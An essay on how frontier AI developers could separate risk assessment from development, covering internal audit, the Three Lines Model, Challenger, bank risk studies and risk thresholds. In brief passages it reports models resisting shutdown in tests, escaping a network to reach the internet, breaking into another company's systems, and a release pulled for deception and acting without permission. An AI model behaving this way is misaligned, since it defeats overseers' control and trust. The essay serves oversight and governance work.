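# Independent risk teams, internal audit and the estimation of catastrophic risk in AI development

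## What do a risk team and an internal auditor do?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several times in each model's life, they must decide whether to train it further, use it inside the company or release it. Any of these steps could contribute to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or people losing control over AI. A *risk team* is a group of staff who do not build the model but assess these risks and challenge how the company handles them. *Internal audit* is a separate function, independent of the executives, that tests whether the company's risk management works and reports its findings to the board of directors. Many financial firms were already organised in a similar way by the early 2000s.

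### One decision at a checkpoint

Suppose a developer is halfway through training a large model and has reached a checkpoint. Here, that means a set point in development at which the company assesses risk and decides whether to proceed, not a saved copy of the model, as engineers use the word. Tests show that the model has become much better at finding flaws in software and at planning laboratory work in biology. The company now has to decide whether to continue training.

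The question matters even though nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that even before release, staff can misuse a model, thieves can steal it, and an autonomous system can itself act harmfully. More training would also make the model more capable, and nobody can forecast exactly which abilities it will gain.

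The development team ran the tests. It knows the model best, operates the safeguards, and is responsible for the risk its work creates. But Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observes that the people who build a model often also evaluate it during training, and that their incentive to move fast may lead them, knowingly or not, to play down a worrying result.

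The risk team uses those results to judge who could get hold of the model, what they would attempt with it, and how likely the safeguards are to stop them. It may ask for a test that the developers skipped. It then estimates the probability of serious harm and makes a recommendation, such as continuing only after the company has restricted access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). After hearing any objections from the risk team, an executive decides what to do.

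Internal auditors examine how the company reached its conclusion about risk. They check how the developers chose which tests to run, whether the risk team saw all the results, and whether anyone carried out the conditions that management set at the previous checkpoint. They do not normally produce their own risk estimate, and they have no vote on the training run. Much of their work happens before or after that decision. Schuett would go a little further and let auditors oversee the discussions of evaluation results and challenge biased interpretations.

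The board decides in advance how much risk the company may take, and it can replace the executives. Its weakness is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend largely on what the executives choose to tell them.

An outside auditor belongs to another organisation and compares what it finds with criteria set in advance, such as a regulation, a standard or the developer's own published safety policy. It may examine the company's procedures or test the model directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Schuett counts METR as an auditor for this reason, but notes that it does not see itself as one.

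### The Three Lines Model

This division of labour follows the Three Lines Model, a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. First-line roles, held by the development team in the example, deliver the product and are responsible for managing its risks. Second-line roles, held by the risk team, provide expertise, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and advice. The board sits above all three lines, and external auditors are outside the company. Despite the numbering, all the roles operate at the same time, and one person or team can hold both first-line and second-line roles.

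Whom a team reports to matters more than which numbered line it belongs to. The development team and the risk team are both part of management, which reports to the board, usually through the chief executive. The chief risk officer, who runs the risk team, may also report directly to the board, as the law requires at some regulated financial institutions. Even then, the IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent, because their support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. *The Three Lines Model*, an IIA explainer from December 2020, describes people who set limits and policies or design risk controls as "in the kitchen making sausages".

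Suppose an AI developer's risk team sets the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, estimates the probability for a new model, and helps design the safeguards that bring it under the maximum. Someone outside the team would still need to check its work, even if the work was honest and skilled.

Internal audit gets its independence from the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive who leads the function, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the chief audit executive without managers present. Auditors make no management decisions and do not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. Under this rule, an auditor who helped build the risk team's method for estimating bioweapons risk could not audit that method soon afterwards. The IIA still expects auditors to talk to managers regularly, since auditors who do not understand the business will ask the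 wrong questions.

So the model separates three activities that people run together in everyday speech. Managing a risk means taking the action that creates or reduces it, and answering for the result. Challenge means questioning the manager's judgement before the decision is made, with enough expertise to change it. *Assurance* is a statement about the whole arrangement by someone who is not responsible for it. The IIA defines it as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence about governance, risk management and control "when compared to established criteria". The criteria matter because without them an auditor can offer an opinion or advice but cannot certify anything. Auditors also grade their assurance as limited or reasonable, depending on how much they checked.

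Schuett distinguishes the two roles by what they report to the board. The chief risk officer reports how high the risk is and what the company has done about it, while the chief audit executive reports how far the directors can trust that account. In the invented case, the risk officer might put the chance of a serious incident before the next checkpoint at an illustrative 1 in 2,000. The chief audit executive might then tell the directors that the developers had left the model's newest tools out of the tests behind that estimate. This finding would give the board a reason to hold off until the risk team has a better estimate.

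Real companies divide these roles less neatly. Internal Auditor's *The Three Lines Intertwined* describes independent testing teams inside second-line functions whose methods and paperwork often resemble those of auditors. On 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, the IIA replaced its earlier position paper with a new statement and published a companion statement on internal audit's part in company-wide risk management. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, agrees in *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), but suspects that the companion statement could also lead auditors to take on work that risk teams commonly do. Protecht has customers on the risk side and the IIA represents auditors, so neither is neutral. The worry is still fair for an AI developer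 with few people who understand the models, because the same experts could easily end up advising on an estimate and then vouching for it.

### Two meanings of "internal audit"

The phrase "internal audit" causes confusion because, as Schuett points out, people use it in two ways. In corporate governance, it means the function just described, which assesses the organisation's risk management, control and governance, provides assurance to the board, and is independent of senior management. Elsewhere, including in much of the literature on AI, it means any audit that an organisation carries out on itself. Such an audit may examine a single model or application without assessing whether risk management works.

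Work can be internal audit in one sense without being so in the other. Engineers who probe their own company's model for dangerous behaviour are doing an internal audit in the loose sense, but they may report to the head of research and give the board no assurance. A company can also hire an outside firm to run some or all of its internal audit function, as Gomez and colleagues note, and that function is still internal audit in the strict sense. Schuett mentions another classification, by Birhane and colleagues, which depends on whether the auditor has a contract with the company and under which METR would count as an internal auditor. From here on, "internal audit" means the corporate function.

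### What the risk team estimates

The word "risk" also has a broad and a narrow definition, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces to two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper prioritises the safety definition for frontier AI, with good reason. Under the broad definition, losing customers to a rival and an engineered epidemic are both risks, and a company could weigh one against the other in a single score.

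Estimates also need to state probability and severity separately. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of one death, but few people would regulate them the same way. A probability of harm also means little without a time period. If a disaster has a 1.1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance over ten years is about 10.5%. A usable estimate therefore specifies both severity and period, as in "the probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, within twelve months of release". For the half-trained model, the natural period might run only to the next checkpoint.

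That still leaves the question of which probability the team should report. The following figures are purely illustrative and concern the attack just defined.

| Situation (illustrative figures) | Absolute risk over twelve months | Risk added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not release the model | 1.0% | none |
| Release without safeguards | 1.6% | 0.6 percentage points |
| Release with safeguards | 1.1% | 0.1 percentage points |

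*Absolute risk* is the total probability of the harm from any cause. The risk added by one model is the difference its release makes, here a row's figure minus the 1.0% that the world faces anyway. *Residual risk* is what remains after the company has counted its safeguards, so it belongs to the bottom row. A developer who puts residual risk at 0.1 points and a critic who puts it at 1.1% may agree on every fact, because the first is reporting that row's added risk and the second its absolute risk.

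A company controls only the risk it adds, which is a reason to judge it by the 0.1 points. But if ten developers each release such a model and the additions simply sum, absolute risk rises from 1.0% to 2.0%, even though each release looks negligible on its own. Each new developer also measures its added risk against a baseline that earlier releases have already raised. An auditor would want to know whether the risk team reported absolute or added risk, and whether it used the same measure at the last checkpoint.

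Estimation is one part of risk management, which Ziosi and colleagues divide into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The company sets its criteria for acceptable risk, looks for ways harm could arise, estimates their likelihood and consequences, compares the result with the criteria, and then reduces the risk until it is acceptable. Writing down the criteria before the analysis gives an auditor something to test against, because a company that chooses them afterwards can make almost any result acceptable.

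### From accounting departments to AI developers

Internal audit as a discipline dates to the 1930s, according to Gomez and colleagues, and its practitioners founded the IIA in 1941. The IIA now has more than 265,000 members (IIA, *The Case for Integrated Assurance*, 2026). The three lines came much later, from finance. Protecht traces them to a 2003 paper in which the United Kingdom's financial regulator remarked that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence". Two European associations, one of risk managers and one of internal auditors, included the scheme in joint guidance in 2010, and the IIA popularised it internationally from 2013. IIA (2020) revised it and dropped "defense" from the name, on the view that risk management should help an organisation reach its goals as well as protect it.

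Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, brought internal audit into the debate on frontier AI developers with a paper first circulated in 2023 and published in *Risk Analysis* in 2024. He found no public evidence that these companies had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He argued that internal auditors could identify ineffective practices, give directors more accurate information, and provide a trusted contact for employees with concerns. For example, an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, and whose research lead threatens to fire them, could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board.

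The evidence that internal audit is useful comes from other industries. The IIA's 2020 explainer cites a global study of fraud in which internal audit detected 15% of reported cases and external audit 4%, although more of the victim organisations had external audits. This supports the idea that insiders with free access notice things that outsiders miss. But it applies only partly to estimates of catastrophic risk. Fraud leaves traces in accounts and someone eventually notices the missing money, while a badly wrong estimate of a rare catastrophe can go undetected for years because no event exposes it.

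Schuett himself names several weaknesses of internal audit. Audits slow development. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. Executives can also capture the audit function through informal pressure, whatever its formal structure, so he wants outside auditors too. And few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett left open how a developer should set up the function and what its staff would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues took up those questions in December 2025, but still found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended beyond individual models and security certificates to company-wide governance.

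## Why keep risk assessment separate from development?

A company could simply ask its developers to estimate the risk of their own model. The case for giving that job to a separate team has four premises:

1. The people who develop a model gain when the company proceeds, and they bear only part of the harm if things go wrong.
2. That interest can bias which evidence they look for and how they read it, even if they are honest.
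3. A team that reports to someone else is less exposed to the bias.
4. The better estimates are worth more than the technical knowledge and time that separation costs.

The argument needs all four. For example, a company might accept that its developers are biased but still leave risk assessment with them, because it expects a separate team to understand the model too poorly to do better.

### What developers gain from going ahead

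If the company with the half-trained model stops training, the development team loses months of work and perhaps its lead over rivals. If it continues and nothing goes wrong, the team gets the credit for a better model. But if someone later uses that model to start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be outside the company.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) describes similar payoffs at banks. Executives and traders can improve short-term results, and therefore their pay, by taking risks that rarely cause losses, though the losses are enormous when they happen. Lenders who expect a government rescue have less reason to restrain this risk-taking.

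Experience at banks suggests that AI developers cannot be relied on to be careful enough just because they would suffer in a global catastrophe like everyone else. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that bank chief executives did not sell down their shares ahead of the 2007–08 crisis and lost huge sums. They also cite Bebchuk and co-authors, who found that top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had cashed out large amounts before those firms collapsed. So some executives had protected much of their wealth, and others did not see the crisis coming even though they had a great deal to lose.

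### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* is the main test case for the claim about bias. It broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

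*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 than to 1 in 100,000.

The managers were confident partly because they left out relevant evidence. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100 for each booster. NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets carried no people. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that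 the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

Officials also took warnings as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one case the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, which would show that the bridge had no safety margin.

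NASA also loosened its standards as problems appeared. At first, it approved an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing, and aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After blades cracked, NASA set the limit for one set of them at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had seen a crack. Later, officials counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI developer could loosen its standards in the same way. For example, testers might find that a model tries to avoid shutdown in 3% of trials, and the developers might accept this because the previous model did so in 2% and nobody was harmed.

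It is harder to show that the managers' interests caused the gap between their estimate and the engineers'. Feynman offered two explanations. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep its funding, or its managers may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. If the second explanation is right, incentives had little to do with the gap, and a better way of passing the engineers' estimates up to managers might have closed it.

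Another difficulty with using *Challenger* as an argument for separation is that the engineers with the realistic figures worked on the shuttle, and their jobs depended on it. Many of them belonged to what is called the first line here. The case shows that an organisation can employ people who understand the danger and still rely on somebody else's number. It is not evidence that people close to a technology cannot judge its risks. A separate risk team would have made the same mistake if it had failed to listen to the engineers.

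Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on *Challenger*'s last flight, give a more detailed picture.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

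The manufacturer's engineers were more optimistic than their customer's, and the independent consultant was the most pessimistic. We would expect this order if having a stake in the engine lowered people's estimates of its risk. But Feynman gathered several of these opinions in informal interviews, and one consultant is a small sample. Independence may also remove a reason for optimism without making an estimate accurate, and the consultant may have been too pessimistic. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. The probability of that record would be about 26% if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight and 7% if it were 2 in 100, although NASA also improved the engines after 1986.

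The strongest evidence for separation in Feynman's appendix concerns the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new release as if it were a customer and took an adversarial attitude to the programmers. The group had found errors only about six times, and each time staff traced the origin to avoid repeating the mistake. Feynman saw none of the gradual loosening of standards that he had found with the boosters and engines, though managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. Part of the difference may be that rerunning a program costs far less than wearing out an engine. AI models resemble the software in that testers can run them many times, but testers cannot learn from those runs who will misuse a model or how.

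### Risk officers at banks

*Challenger* concerns a single organisation. Researchers have compared larger numbers of banks, many of which have a chief risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using six facts:

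- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The outcome was *tail risk*, defined as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The sample average was 4.7%.

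Between 1995 and 2010, a bank with an index one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical gap between banks) had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the statistical model. Its average loss on the worst days was therefore 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks. During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks with a similarly higher index before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, so the remaining differences were in the officer's rank and pay and in the board's committee.

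Aebi and colleagues examined whether banks' share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008 were related to whom the risk officer reported to. Banks did significantly better than the others if the risk officer reported directly to the board, and significantly worse if the officer reported to the chief executive. But information on reporting lines was available for only 85 banks. The risk officer reported to the board in seven of them and to the chief executive in six, so a few unusual banks could have produced the result. In the wider sample of 372 banks, neither having a risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a detectable difference to share returns.

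Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. According to Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, the study found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to take more risk between 1995 and 2010, judged by their use of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset, and banks use them both to gamble and to insure themselves. Pernell and her co-authors attribute the increase to *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something responsible allow themselves more leeway afterwards.

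The two findings may be compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading had, if anything, very slightly lower tail risk, so derivatives trading may be a poor measure of that risk. The studies also differ in what they count, since one looks at whether a bank appointed a risk officer and the other at whether that officer had high rank and an attentive board.

All these results are correlations, and banks' caution could explain them, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that had high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks. This looks more like a fixed culture than learning from a bad experience. After further statistical tests, Ellul and Yerramilli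 concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their result, but they admit that it is very hard to separate the effect of risk management from that of banks' risk preferences. The bias could also run the other way, if banks that plan to take large risks hire strong risk managers to cope with them.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues used a change in the law to try to isolate the cause. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. The researchers compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, before and after the law. Fourteen banks had to set up a committee, and the committees had no detectable effect on risk. Only four had to appoint a risk officer. Their shares ended up more volatile than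 the comparison would predict, by about 23% of the median level, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, and four banks are far too few to settle the matter. One explanation the researchers suggest is that banks filled the new posts without giving them any power.

Based on these studies, I think a regulator would probably achieve little just by requiring a company to create the post.

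 Rank, pay and access to the board may matter more, though the evidence for that comes from banks that chose their own arrangements.

Banks resemble AI developers in that a few people can profit from risks that fall largely on others, and the business is so complex that outsiders struggle to see how much risk it is taking. But researchers can use a bank's share price to measure its losses on about a dozen bad days every year, and they have no similar count of AI catastrophes for comparing companies. Share prices also reflect losses to investors, while a risk team at an AI developer is mainly concerned with deaths among the public. An AI developer makes a few large decisions, some of which it cannot reverse, whereas a bank can reduce a risky position gradually. The bank studies can therefore inform how to give a risk team influence, but nobody can use a 13% fall in banks' tail risk to estimate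 how much such a team would lower the probability of an engineered epidemic.

### What separation costs

A separate risk team knows less about a model than its developers do. The developers have watched the model change for months, and they know which test results are odd and which safeguards are fragile. A risk team that sees only a summary could miss a danger that any developer would have spotted.

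This objection is about trading one kind of error for another. Measure errors in factors of ten, so that an estimate ten times too low has an error of one. Call a team's consistent tendency to go too low its bias, and the scatter that comes from ignorance and chance its spread. Then

expected squared error = bias² + spread²

A group's mean squared error is its bias squared plus its spread squared. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a bias of 1 and a spread of 0.3, for an error of 1.09. A risk team with a bias of 0.2 and a spread of 0.7 has an error of 0.53, so separation helps even though the team knows much less. If the developers' bias were only 0.5, their error would be 0.34, and the company should leave the assessment to them. This measure weights overestimates and underestimates equally, but underestimating the risk of a catastrophe is usually the more harmful mistake, which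 favours the less biased team. At NASA, managers' and engineers' risk estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Neither the bias nor the spread is known for AI developers, so whether separation is worthwhile remains a judgement.

A company can also reduce the loss of knowledge by recruiting risk staff from development, letting them attend technical meetings, and passing the engineers' own estimates to the decision-maker unedited. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a different option, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits they have set in advance. This keeps the modelling with the people who have the technical knowledge, but auditors who arrive late may have to work with whatever evidence the developers chose to collect.

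Another worry is that developers will feel less responsible for risk once a separate team assesses it. Moral licensing would have this effect, and so would the belief that the risk team will catch any mistake. Under the Three Lines Model, developers remain responsible for managing the risk, but a written policy will not change how they feel. A more practical remedy is to have developers write down and sign their own estimate before they see the risk team's, then explain any large difference to the executive who decides.

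Separate risk assessment also takes time, and a developer may argue that the delay lets a less careful rival get ahead. That could be a good reason to proceed despite a high risk, but it doesn't justify reporting a lower risk. Keeping the estimate separate from the decision lets the executive see both the danger and the argument for accepting it.

The hardest objection to answer is that a formally separate risk team can still depend on the developers it assesses. If the head of research approves the team's budget, allocates its computing time and decides which results it sees, formal separation changes very little. Schuett warns that internal auditors face a similar problem.

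### How to tell whether a team is independent

An organisation chart says little about these matters, but a few questions about power and access can reveal a good deal.

The first thing to check is who appoints, pays and dismisses the head of the risk team. If the executive in charge of development can do any of these alone, the head has a personal reason to avoid unwelcome estimates. Requiring the board's consent for a dismissal would help, as would pay that does not depend on release dates or revenue. The head's seniority is also worth checking. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations.

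Reporting risks directly to the board helps only if the directors want to hear bad news. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis, and in some analyses did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which involved risks that turned out badly. This is a reason to check what an AI developer's directors stand to gain from a release.

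The risk team also needs access to the raw test results and the current version of the model, enough computing power to run its own tests, and permission to talk to engineers without their managers present. For the half-trained model, a simple check is whether the team could order a new biology test this week without the development team's permission. If it could not, the developers control part of the evidence for the estimate. Records of requests that the developers refused or delayed would show how often this matters.

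An executive may have good reasons to overrule the risk team, but should give those reasons in writing. The board should see them, along with the team's original estimate, before the company takes a step it cannot undo. The risk team also needs protection against pressure to soften its findings. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, the commission's chairman, William Rogers, tried to persuade Feynman to tone down his criticism of NASA, and Feynman threatened to resign from the commission if it left his report out. He could make that threat because he did not depend on Rogers for his living. An employee of an AI developer usually depends on the company, so the job has to include the right to put a dissenting estimate before the board.

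## When should risk be estimated, and what level should stop the work?

A risk team that can present its estimate to the board still has to decide when to make one, and the directors need to know how high the estimate must be before the company stops work. In the policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, developers typically test their models during training and before and after deployment. A risk estimate depends on these test results, but also on who has access to the model and how well the safeguards work. Access and safeguards change as the model moves from plan to product, so the team has to redo the estimate at each stage.

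### From the first plan to the last review

Before a training run there is no model to test, but the company can roughly forecast how capable the new model will be from the computing power and data it plans to use. It does this with *scaling laws*, which are regularities observed in earlier models. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that such forecasts are weaker for models specialised in fields like biology and for models that reason at length before answering. Before the run, the company also decides whether to start and which protections must exist on the first day, including security against theft.

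*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the research organisation SaferAI, recommends doing most of the risk work before the final training run. Strong containment takes a long time to build, and no release date is pressing yet. A developer can also gather evidence before it commits to the run. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on hold while it studied smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Smaller runs cost less and are informative, though some abilities may appear only in the large one.

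Once training is under way, the team can test intermediate versions and compare the results with the forecast. If the half-trained model has already reached the biology score the company expected at the end, the team has reason to distrust the other forecasts. It still does not know what the finished model will do, or how much capability later tuning and new tools will add. The company can continue, continue under tighter restrictions, or stop.

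Scheduled tests cannot catch what happens between them. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI also runs continuous monitoring. Help Net Security reports that the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring can limit the damage from an escape, but the risk team also has to revise any estimate that assumed the network was closed. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary practices that advise organisations to start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary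 SI incident practices*.

Internal deployment gives a model wider reach, because employees may connect it to the company's code, messages and infrastructure. The team can now test the trained model, but nobody has seen how it behaves over months of real work. The risk estimate helps determine who may use the model and with what permissions. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that some exposure comes even earlier. Testers need access to a model before they have any results, and a model that is good at manipulating people could manipulate them. The team should therefore make a brief estimate before testing and use it to set the conditions for the tests.

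Companies have treated internal deployment less consistently than release. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a stricter process, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before public release.

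By the time of release, the company has records of internal use and tests of the safeguards, but it does not know what millions of strangers will try. Häggström notes that users kept finding unknown abilities in leading models for months after release. The company must also choose how to release the model. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot recall published weights. OpenAI cancelled one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case shows that a developer will cancel a release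 over bad behaviour, but not that an estimate of catastrophic risk would have stopped the release.

A model's risk can change after release even if the model does not. Someone may find a way around its refusals, or a more skilled group of attackers may appear. Caputo and colleagues suggest combining the old test results with new information about threats. When a new technique might improve a whole group of similar older models, they suggest testing one representative. The company then decides whether to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. It should list in advance which changes are material enough to require a review. Otherwise, the people who make a change will be able to decide that it doesn't need one.

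Scheduled reviews are meant to catch slow changes that no single event reveals. Under European rules, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. By then the team can examine incidents and actual misuse, though it will miss whatever nobody detected. Six months is also a long time in this industry. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so scheduled reviews can only supplement the other reviews.

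### One model or the whole company

Most of these reviews cover a single model, because the company has to make a decision about that model, but some risks are company-wide. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI responded by tightening controls on the research environments that many of its models use. A weakness in such an environment raises the risk from every model inside it. A risk team that assesses each model separately may count that weakness several times or leave it out every time.

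A model can also affect its successor if a company uses it to write training data for the successor or grade its answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI now recommends that developers be able to trace all such uses of a model that turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Campos and colleagues propose a *risk register*, a running list that records each risk from the company's riskiest model, before and after safeguards. This keeps attention on the worst case but can understate the total. For example, if five models each added a separate 0.05% risk, together they would add about 0.25%. A company-wide estimate, like those in Anthropic's periodic risk reports, can add up the risks from all models and account for the security of the company's buildings and networks. It is too coarse to show whether one model is ready for release,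 so a developer needs both the register and the company-wide estimate.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Suppose the risk team estimates that continuing to train the half-trained model adds 0.1% to the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Whether this should stop the work depends on a limit set beforehand, but developers have mostly set limits of a different kind.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. Under a rule in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer whose model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must prevent consumers from easily getting that help, and must delay the model if it cannot. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on this rule. OpenAI's *Our updated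 Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and requires adequate safeguards before deployment. Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards during development too.

A *risk threshold* is the probability and severity of harm above which a developer should not proceed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. This rule limits only the risk that the system adds to what already exists.

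Risk thresholds are appealing because they concern the harm people care about. A model's biology score does not show how many people might die, and two companies whose models score the same may have very different safeguards. A risk threshold, like any criterion fixed in advance, is also hard to adjust to fit the result. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions. They also warn that a strict limit rewards low estimates, which is another reason to have someone outside the development team make the estimate. They therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would use the computing power used in training only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

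Auditors also need a threshold to be precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a good test of this, which is whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree that a given model had crossed the threshold. Companies had made little progress on quantifying their thresholds by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a quantified probability and severity, because the framework gave no probability for any of its risks.

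Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. The company said it was applying tougher safeguards. Even so, NASA's treatment of cracked turbine blades gives the board good reason to compare the old and new limits whenever a company revises them just as a model reaches them.

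### From a limit to something engineers can measure

The SaferAI framework connects the two kinds of threshold. A company first sets a *risk tolerance*, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then pairs two indirect measurements: a *key risk indicator* for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a *key control indicator* for the protection, such as how often people get round the model's refusals. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a particular level of security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

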